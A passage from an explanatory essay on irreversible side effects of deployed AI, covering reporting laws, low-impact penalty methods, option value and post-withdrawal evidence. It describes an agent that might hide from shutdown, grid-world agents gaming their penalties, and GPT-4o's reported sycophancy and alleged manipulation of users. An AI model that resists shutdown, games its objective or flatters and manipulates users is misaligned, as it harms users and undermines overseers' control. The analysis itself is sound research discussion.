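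New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shortens the deadline to 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed this amendment in March 2026, but the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

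The EU's rules cover more kinds of ordinary harm. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). This duty began on 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The Code adds deadlines for its signatories and includes serious harm to a person's mental health. It also asks signatories to search media reports, social media and research papers for incidents, and to report related patterns such as near misses.

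Providers of high-risk systems, including some used in hiring and lending, have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires these reports within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and certain other incidents. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the main rules for many of these systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The reporting duty is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and it is unclear whether the duty has any practical effect before those rules apply.

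| Rule | Time allowed for a report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Begins 1 January 2027 |
| EU, advanced general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the Code | In force |
| EU, high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | Main rules for many systems postponed to December 2027 |

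Almost all these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident or has good reason to suspect one. They can shorten the time between discovery and official action, but they do little about undiscovered harm. The monitoring in the EU Code is the main exception, and it lets companies choose their methods.

Reports can still help regulators connect cases that look isolated to each company. Outsiders will find this harder, because California and New York both exempt the reports from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), California may share them with its legislature and governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. California will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027, and New York will produce one from 2028.

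### When scale speeds detection

Critics of the argument can reply that having more users also means having more people who could report a harm. Suppose one in a hundred people who suffer a harm complains about it. If 0.10% of 1.2 billion users are harmed, they will make about 12,000 complaints, and a rise to 0.11% would add another 1,200. Chance alone would usually change the total by only a hundred or so, so the rise would stand out. For a product with 120,000 users, the same rise would increase the expected number of complaints from 1.2 to 1.3, which nobody would notice.

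Real complaints also rise and fall with news coverage and the number of new users, so the signal is less clear than this. The point still holds, and users who see an absurd answer can also post it online, where others recognise the same fault.

A provider also sees all of its traffic. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations, enough to estimate a problem's rate at 0.076% with a sampling error of only about 0.004 percentage points. A medical association, by contrast, cannot read what a million doctors told their patients last week. A provider that ran the same analysis every week could spot many changes long before a court or a newspaper did.

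How much this helps depends on whether users can recognise the harm. They quickly notice praise for a terrible idea or code that doesn't run, so scale is probably a net advantage for faults like these. The April 2025 update is good evidence for this.

Other harms take users longer to recognise. People may not discover that they have lost a skill until the assistant is unavailable. A large number of users still makes these harms easier to detect, but only if enough people connect the harm to the assistant and report it.

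When users never recognise a harm, a larger audience can make it harder to detect. If a billion users gave a thumbs-up to conversations that misled them, as some Claude users apparently did, a company that relied on ratings would become more confident that its product was working.

Harm to people other than the user is also easy to miss, because a rejected tenant or a user's sister who gets no apology may not know that software was involved. Even a provider that reads every conversation sees only the user's side of a quarrel.

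Researchers can still detect these harms outside the product by testing people's skills without the assistant, checking users' beliefs against the facts and interviewing the people around them. The EU Code lists regular dialogue with affected people as an example of monitoring, so a company could survey users' relatives as part of its existing commitments. Such a survey would be cheap compared with training a model, but in 2026 none of these rules specifically required one.

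## Irreversibility: what counts as impossible to undo

The fifth step of the argument is that by the time people notice a side effect, undoing it is very costly or impossible. People use "irreversible" for both cases. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, doubts that there is a clear line between reversible and irreversible effects, and suggests asking how much reversal would cost. A developed site can often become a forest again if somebody pays enough, but nobody can bring back 200 people who died from polluted air.

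A claim that something is too costly to undo is vague unless it specifies how much money and time are available. Probably no large hospital could retrain its staff to use paper records within a week, but some probably could within two years. What counts as impossible also depends on technology. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, allows that people may one day recreate extinct species.

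### People, systems and compensation

Harm to people can be permanent even if the system that caused it later recovers completely. Polluted air clears after a factory closes, but the deaths it caused can't be undone. A system can also be hard to restore when nobody has suffered a lasting injury. For example, residents of a town where everyone navigates by app might find it very hard to go back to paper maps.

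Restoring something is also different from compensating for its loss. Seven insurers paid United Airlines for losses in the CrowdStrike outage, but money could not let a passenger attend a funeral that had already taken place. The US Supreme Court combined the two ideas in 1987, when it called environmental injury irreparable because money can seldom remedy it and because it often lasts a long time. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that a repair may be possible but not good enough, and that outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is good enough.

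| Loss | Can anyone restore what was there before? | What has changed | What can compensation do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death | No | A person, and those close to them | Support the family |
| Secrecy of a model's weights | No, once strangers have copies | Who can run the model | Pay for defences against misuse |
| A skill | Usually, with practice and a teacher | A person, or a whole profession | Pay someone else to do the work |
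| A belief | Often, but not what people did because of it | A person, and sometimes their relationships | Very little |
| A language | In part, if good records exist | A community | Very little |

Releasing a model's weights is a clear example of an action in AI that can't be undone. The weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy and use to run the model on their own hardware. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. A company can ask websites to remove a file, but it can't delete or update the copies on strangers' computers, or even find out how many there are. People who have the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

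A release of model weights can be irreversible but harmless. The 2023 LLaMA models are far weaker than those available in 2026, so few people would now pay much to recall them. Releasing weights also protects users from losing access to a model, because anyone with a copy can keep using it, whereas ChatGPT's users had to persuade OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o.

A skill that one person can easily relearn may be very hard to restore once a whole profession has lost it. An engineer who has forgotten how to find faults unaided can relearn from a colleague, but if all the engineers have forgotten, they have to work it out from manuals and trial and error.

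The right evidence can quickly reverse a change in someone's beliefs, but it may not reverse the consequences. For example, a user may come to see again that a quarrel with their sister was partly their own fault, but by then she may have stopped answering their calls.

A language can be partly recovered after its last native speaker has died. Cornish had fallen out of everyday use by about 1800, and enthusiasts reconstructed it from old texts in the twentieth century. UNESCO stopped classing it as extinct in 2010. The revivers had to guess at some of the pronunciation and borrow or invent many words, so the revived language is similar to the old one but not identical. They would have had nothing to work from if nobody had written Cornish down or recorded it.

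### Hysteresis

An effect shows hysteresis when it does not reverse after its cause is removed. Suppose a team of engineers who are in practice can find 20 faults a day by hand, and their manager pays for an AI assistant only when they can't keep up. After a year of relying on the assistant, the engineers are out of practice and can find only 8 faults a day by hand. The manager will then keep paying for the assistant until the workload falls to 8 faults a day, even though the team could once handle 20 without it.

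| Year | Faults to find each day | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | By hand |
| 2 | 21 | Assistant |
| 3 | 15 | Assistant |
| 4 | 9 | Assistant |
| 5 | 7 | By hand |

By year 3 the rush is over and the workload is back to its year 1 level, but the team still uses the assistant. The team switches to the assistant when the load rises above 20 and returns to the old method only when it falls to 8 or below. Between those levels, the method depends on the team's history as well as its workload.

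Hysteresis usually makes a change hard to undo but seldom impossible. The manager could retrain the engineers in year 3 instead of waiting for the workload to fall. But if the engineers lost the skill entirely, no fall in the workload would bring the old method back unless somebody retaught it.

The gap between the two switching points depends on how strongly the new state reinforces itself. Suppose a new messaging service is worth *p* to each resident of a town, plus a further *b* if everyone else uses it too, and the old service is worth 10. While nobody uses the new service, people switch when *p* rises above 10. Once everyone uses it, they stay until *p* falls below 10 − *b*. If *b* is 6, they leave only when *p* is below 4. If *b* is more than 10, they stay even if *p* falls to zero.

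### Why people don't simply go back

Social causes of hysteresis include network effects, as in the messaging example, and lost skills. Dependence, the entrenchment in Collingridge's dilemma, is broader than either. A hospital that uses an assistant to write its records may redesign its billing, shifts and training on the assumption that the assistant will remain available.

Some people also gain a vested interest in a new system because their jobs and contracts come to depend on it. Even officials with nothing to gain may be reluctant to reverse a decision. Sunstein discusses a 1989 ruling in which the judge Stephen Breyer described an instinct "not to tear down projects once they are built". Breyer concluded that courts should sometimes halt a project before officials have studied its environmental effects, because officials are unlikely to change their minds if they get the study when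 the project is nearly finished.

People can also forget the alternative. An engineer who joined the team in year 3 has never found a fault by hand and has no reason to miss it. As the older engineers retire, complaints about the change may die away even though the loss is as large as before. A manager who judged the assistant by complaints would then conclude that the problem had gone away.

All of these take time. People can form a habit within weeks, but forgetting an alternative may take a generation. OpenAI's rollback of April 2025 came within days, before skills could fade or hospitals could redesign their work. Hysteresis is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid leaving a side effect in place for years than to avoid a brief trial.

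### Measuring what an action rules out

AI safety researchers have looked for ways to make a system avoid irreversible changes without anyone having to list them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin by defining how reachable one state of the world, *y*, is from another, *x*:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

*N* is the number of steps the system needs to get from *x* to *y*, π is the plan it follows, and E is the average over chance events. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and one that the system can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, the number of steps makes no difference, so the measure covers only changes that are impossible to undo, whereas a lower γ also covers those that take a long time to undo.

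A simple penalty would be 1 − *R*, where *R* is the reachability of the state the world would have been in if the system had done nothing. But a robot that has broken one vase can never reach that state, so it already incurs the maximum penalty of 1, and breaking a hundred more vases would not increase it.

Relative reachability avoids this by considering every possible state:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) × Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

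Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the baseline state used for comparison, and |*S*| is the number of possible states. *d* is the average loss of reachability across all states. The system's score is its ordinary reward minus β*d*, where β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot will walk round a vase to avoid the penalty but will still break eggs for an omelette, because the reward is large.

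The penalty grows with the damage, but it may level off quickly. Suppose a room holds ten vases that nobody can mend, and γ is 1. Each vase can be whole or broken, so breaking one rules out half of the possible arrangements and gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking all ten gives 0.999. The tenth vase adds only about 0.001, although its owner may value it as much as the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could reduce this problem if someone knew the right weights.

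The idea was tested in small grid worlds. In one, the shortest route to a goal involved pushing a box into a corner, from which the agent could not retrieve it. Agents with no penalty or the simple penalty took this route. Agents with the relative penalty took a slightly longer route that kept the box movable.

The baseline also matters. When the baseline was the starting state, agents took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it is irreversible. Some agents whose baseline was a world in which they had never acted rescued a vase from a belt, collected their reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

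*Attainable utility preservation* extends the idea from states to goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its objective is wrong. Its designers can correct the objective straight away, but the equipment stays broken. The method therefore penalises the robot for changing its ability to pursue other goals, which might include the one its designers meant to give it.

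In the version that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used, the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* becomes

*R*(AUP) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*n*) × Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*R*(*s*, *a*) is now the ordinary reward, *n* is the number of other goals, and *Q*ᵢ is how well the system could do at goal *i* after the action. Doing nothing is written ∅, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. If it covered only losses, a robot might hide from the people who wanted to switch it off, because staying on would leave it better able to pursue almost any goal.

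The other goals can be random. Broken equipment is an obstacle to many goals, so a system that protects its ability to pursue a few random ones will often protect its ability to pursue the right one too. In the 2019 grid worlds, five random goals were enough. The 2020 experiments used only one extra goal, in a much more complicated game with living patterns that an agent could disturb. Across four tasks, the penalised agents caused between 28% and about 75% as much disturbance as ordinary agents. Avoiding side effects did not always reduce reward. On one task, the penalised agents caused less than half as much disturbance and earned 11% more reward.

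These are substantial reductions, but much of the damage remained, and raising λ did not simply remove it, since the agent stopped moving when λ was high enough. Lindner and colleagues describe the same difficulty in settings where small actions have unpredictable consequences, with the system doing nothing under a strong penalty and still causing real side effects under a weak one.

Nobody can calculate these penalties exactly for a society. Krakovna and colleagues compared every pair of states, which is feasible only in toy worlds. Naiff and Goel (2023) also point out in *Low-impact agency* that both measures concern what the agent itself can still achieve, a problem that better computers would not fix. For example, an assistant that can write essays in any style loses none of its options when its users forget how to write one.

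### Why a limit on one copy may not limit a million

Suppose a million copies of an assistant each work with a different engineer, and a skill dies out if more than half a million engineers stop practising it. Each copy gains 0.01 points by doing the whole job itself, and losing the skill subtracts 50,000 points. If every copy does the whole job, together they gain 10,000 points but the skill dies out, for a net loss of 40,000.

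A single copy that compares acting with doing nothing receives a penalty of zero, because the other 999,999 copies are enough to eliminate the skill whatever this one does. Multiplying the penalty by a thousand would still give zero. Testing one copy before release would not reveal the problem either, because one engineer who stops practising does not threaten the skill.

Penalising each copy separately fails here because the damage depends on a threshold that no copy crosses alone, which is common where there is hysteresis. It would work as well for a million copies as for one if the harms simply added up, as when each copy breaks its own vase. Penalising every copy by an equal share of the 50,000 points would solve the problem, since each share is 0.05 points and each copy stands to gain only 0.01. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) takes this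 approach. Each agent plans with a model of the world that leaves out the agents' joint effects, and a supervising program divides the joint penalty among them. But the program can divide the penalty only if somebody already knows about the joint effect.

Fixed limits on individual agents have a similar weakness. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a company whose purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000. The company was willing to risk losing $250,000 in total. A price alert sometimes prompted all the agents to try to buy at once. With ten agents, the company stayed within its total limit. With 50 it exceeded it by a factor of 2.4 on average, and with 1,000 by a factor of 48, although every agent obeyed its own rules. Dividing the $250,000 equally among 1,000 agents would leave each with $250, too little to cover the risk on a typical $15,000 order.

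*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes penalising an AI for making the world differ from one in which nobody had switched it on. It then describes how people could deliberately use two AIs, each with a low impact by this standard, to produce a large and useful effect together. The same loophole would also allow a large and harmful effect.

For a product with a billion users, it therefore makes sense to compare a world with the whole product to a world without it. A company that trains one model for everyone is well placed to do this, since it chooses the behaviour of every copy at once. The main difficulty is predicting how a society would respond, which grid-world experiments cannot show.

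### What it is worth to keep a choice open

If people can't predict whether an effect will be harmful, it may be worth giving something up to stay able to reverse it. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out a version of this argument for irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher's example was whether to log a virgin redwood forest before anyone knew what it was worth. If the forest was preserved, loggers could still cut it down the next year, but cutting it down would be permanent.

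Suppose that deploying an AI system brings a gain of 10 in the first year. After that, it brings a further gain of 20 with probability 0.6 or a loss of 30 with probability 0.4, and people find out which at the end of the first year.

| Choice | First year | Later, if it goes well | Later, if it goes badly | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 10 | 20 | −30 | 10 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 20 | 0 | 12 |
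| Deploy reversibly | 10 | 20 | 0 | 22 |

Committing now is worth 10 + 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 10. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12, because it gives up the first-year gain of 10 but avoids the loss, since nobody deploys the system after bad news. If people can withdraw the system completely and without loss, deploying it now is worth 10 + 12 = 22, because they keep the first-year gain and still avoid the later loss.

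Quasi-option value is the value of what people learn by delaying an irreversible decision. The OECD calculates it as how much more waiting is worth than the best immediate commitment, which here is 12 − 10 = 2. *What's the Option?* uses the term only for the value of learning once people have decided to wait, which here is 12 because waiting without learning anything would be worth zero. Both definitions leave the calculation of the best choice unchanged, and the OECD warns against adding quasi-option value to the other benefits as if it were separate.

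Waiting is better than committing only if the chance of a bad outcome is above one third, because waiting gives up 10 for certain to avoid a possible loss of 30. If that chance were 20%, committing would be worth 20 and waiting 16.

Partial reversibility can still be valuable. If withdrawing the system after bad news left some permanent damage, deploying it would still be better than waiting as long as that damage and the loss from withdrawal totalled less than 25. A company that hosts a model on its own servers may be able to meet this condition, while one that publishes the weights is much closer to committing now.

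The table also assumes that people learn the answer without deploying anything. Many side effects appear only in use, so people may learn nothing by waiting a year, and the wait would then be worth zero. In that case, a trial can be the best choice. If 1% of users tried the system for a year and suffered any harm permanently, but their experience revealed the answer, the expected total would be 11.98, almost as good as learning without deployment. However, such trials often miss rare and slow harms, and a trial that gives the wrong answer can be worse than none.

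Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result covered all-or-nothing choices, but a company can deploy a system to a few users or to many. Later economists found that when a choice is a matter of degree, the prospect of learning does not always favour the more flexible option. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the result still holds widely and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

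There is little evidence about how large quasi-option value is. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. By contrast, in a small survey of 158 people about a polluted lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of what people would pay for cleaner water.

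### Every choice forecloses something

Sunstein's most basic objection is that every loss is irreversible because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon can never spend the same afternoon working. Any action looks irreversible if described narrowly enough, so calling it irreversible doesn't by itself justify special precautions. Many permanent losses, such as the loss of wisdom teeth, are also too trivial to justify them.

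Delay can also do irreversible harm. Suppose the first-year gain of 10 in the example is ten lives that a medical assistant would save. Waiting is still the better choice by the arithmetic, but those ten people will die during the delay. In 2002, Sunstein argued that because every option carries risks, universal precaution would forbid every step, "including no step at all".

Sunk costs, which people can't recover, can be a reason either to wait or to act early. A hospital that trains its staff every year to work without its AI system will not get the money back if the system never fails. This is a reason to wait for evidence before paying for the training. But if the staff lose the skill in the meantime, the hospital may be unable to restore it by the time it has that evidence.

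Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, examine a conflict between two irreversibilities in the case of Asian carp, which have spread up the Mississippi towards the Great Lakes. Conventional wisdom holds that the fish will be impossible to remove once they are established in the lakes, which is a reason to act early, but the measures against them have large sunk costs, which is a reason to wait. If acting becomes worthwhile only after the fish have passed the point of no return, the damage is inevitable.

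Sunstein also discusses the argument that future generations will probably be richer and know more, and so will be better able to deal with whatever goes wrong. This is a fair point about damage that money and knowledge can repair, such as the loss of a skill that good manuals describe, but not about the loss of a language that nobody recorded. Keeping options open also costs money, which may come from the people who can least afford it.

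Sunstein still finds the idea of irreversibility useful in two ways. First, when a loss would be serious and hard to reverse, and people expect to learn more, they should sometimes pay extra to stay flexible. Second, some losses deserve attention because nothing else can replace what is lost, as with a species or a friendship. Such things are not infinitely valuable, and people routinely trade them against other goods, but money is not a substitute for them.

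The distinction between people and systems answers part of the objection about delay. A company that waits a year may fail people whom nobody can help later, but it can usually still deploy the system afterwards. Once it has released the weights, or once the last teachers of a skill have died, nobody can choose again. This difference is only a tendency, because delay can also close off choices, for instance if a worse product becomes the standard in the meantime. It justifies giving up more for the choice that people can still change, and how much more depends on the harm that each choice would do.

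Flexibility can also be a weakness. Sunstein gives the example of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would not resist the Sirens. A company that can withdraw a model at any time may keep finding reasons not to, particularly if its users like the model and its revenue depends on them. It could bind itself before the launch by stating publicly which results would trigger a withdrawal and giving somebody outside the company the power to enforce that commitment.

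## After withdrawal: evidence on which effects persist

A side effect of an AI system may persist after a company withdraws the system. The best test of this would measure people before they use a system, while they use it and after they lose it, and compare them with similar people who never had it. Hardly any studies do all of this, so several of the results below have more than one explanation.

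### Switching a feed on and off

In 2023, the social network X let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they didn't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, used this setting to run an experiment without X's cooperation.

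The researchers recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov and asked which feed each person was using. They then randomly assigned everyone to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters had started on the algorithmic feed and the rest on the chronological one. Within each group, the researchers compared people who switched feeds with those who stayed, which let them measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

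| View at the end | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans (average) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Criminal investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

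Switching the algorithm on moved these views in a conservative direction by about 5 to 7 percentage points, but switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on shifted views by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off shifted them by 0.017 in the same direction. The *p*-value for that second estimate was 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A full reversal would have been −0.12, so the experiment was large enough to detect one. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

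The accounts people follow probably explain part of the asymmetry. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11.3% and 26.7%. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, they would have seen about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change whom they followed.

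The experiment didn't directly test whether this asymmetry is hysteresis, because nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it on had previously chosen to avoid it, while most of those who switched it off had kept the default. The first group was older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who want control over their feed may also differ in ways that surveys don't measure. The algorithm may never have influenced its regular users much, in which case switching it off had little to reverse.

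The table above gives some evidence that the effects persist. After seven weeks, the people who had switched the algorithm on held views close to those of its long-term users, which is what we would expect if the algorithm had earlier moved the long-term users in the same way. The resemblance could also be a coincidence, since the two groups differed to begin with. Switching the algorithm on for a random group and then off again would be a much better test. Celia Díaz Catalán, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), noted that nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over a longer period.

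The experiment also changes how to read an earlier study. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) reports that these users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but that their political attitudes did not detectably change. This is weaker evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence than it seemed, because the study only switched the algorithm off and so could not distinguish an algorithm that had no effect from one whose effect persisted. Meta's algorithms in 2020 may also have been less influential than X's in 2023.

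Leaving a platform entirely may do more than changing its settings. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised. Deactivating cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the algorithm. If those accounts sustain the effect, a platform could try to reverse it by asking users to review whom they follow, which would be inexpensive and easy to test.

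### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which remained ChatGPT's default model until 7 August, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some people complained that the change had broken the way they worked, while others felt they had lost a companion. Three days later, Altman said the company would bring GPT-4o back. He called the sudden removal a mistake and wrote that people's attachment to particular models "feels different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies.

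*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o over nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for instance as a friend, and 13% described depending on it for work. Users also seem to have objected to being forced to change. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that about half of the posts describing the change as forced or imposed also demanded rights for users, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Grief was about equally common in both groups. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so the findings apply to the protesters, not to ChatGPT users in general.

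OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that is a share of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025, it is 800,000 people. The percentage understates how popular the model was among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If one user in twenty paid (an invented figure), 2% of paying users chose it each day.

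The second withdrawal prompted more protest than the first. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that they peaked around the retirement and then gradually declined. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with it, and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Only 2.3% of posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives. The data end about six weeks after the retirement, too early to show whether these people settled on another model.

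Some researchers see a risk of lock-in here. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which examined reactions in Japanese, argues that emotional attachment makes a model harder to discontinue, and that companies may keep old models running to avoid a backlash, even ones with known safety problems. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The events of August 2025 fit this argument well.

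The events of February 2026 do not amount to lock-in, meaning a state that sustains itself and has become very hard to leave. Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its withdrawal, but OpenAI completed it 190 days after the first attempt, despite a larger protest. One reason the withdrawal succeeded may be that GPT-4o had no network effect, so each user could move to a newer model separately, and most did.

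Some of what people liked about GPT-4o may have persisted after its withdrawal. OpenAI said that feedback from users who wanted it back had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust how warm the model sounded. GPT-4o had helped to form the preferences that shaped its successors, which makes this a feedback loop. The loop is harmful only if the flattery returned with the warmth. OpenAI said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so the company at least regarded warmth and flattery as separable.

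Withdrawing the model was also reversible, as long as OpenAI kept the weights. The company switched GPT-4o back on in August 2025. It could not have recreated GPT-4o's character by training a new model, according to an OpenAI developer cited by The Decoder, because a model's character varies randomly with each training run.

Seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 allege much more serious harm. They accuse the company of releasing GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions* (Ortutay, 2025). The plaintiffs acted for six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them.

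More suits followed after OpenAI had retired the model. Eight US states filed complaints on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege, among other things, that the sycophancy of some OpenAI models is evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco the same day, and their lawyers expect these to join many earlier cases in a single California proceeding. Later that month, a couple sued over their daughter's death, alleging that ChatGPT had helped her stop taking her epilepsy medicine. No court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026).

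These are allegations, and it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a death when the person may already have been ill or in distress. If some are true, GPT-4o permanently harmed people even though OpenAI could remove it from ChatGPT in a day.

### Do doctors lose skills when they use AI?

Some of the most direct evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

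*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on randomly chosen days. In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of patients examined on days without AI (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

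The researchers compared one period with another, so the random choice of days doesn't rule out other causes of the fall in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference between the periods.

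When the doctors used the tool, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' own performance had declined and that the tool made up only part of the loss. But the same pattern would appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per examination barely changed.

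A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skills after using AI and treated this study as an early signal. The study also did not test withdrawal, because the doctors were still using AI on other days. Doctors who rely on the tool might pay less attention on days without it even if they have forgotten nothing, and that bad habit could disappear soon after the tool is withdrawn.

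A newer trial in Norway did remove the tool. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
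| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a final rate from about 23% to 31%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a collapse in skill, but it doesn't rule out a fall of five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

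The trial might also have missed a loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and never become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, so normal improvement could have hidden a decline. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

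Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies are compatible if doctors perform worse while they regularly use AI and recover once it is withdrawn. This is plausible, but the studies involved different doctors, tools and measures, and neither tracked both a decline and a recovery in the same doctor. Other results are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues cite research by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on measures of quality, though the study included only six doctors.

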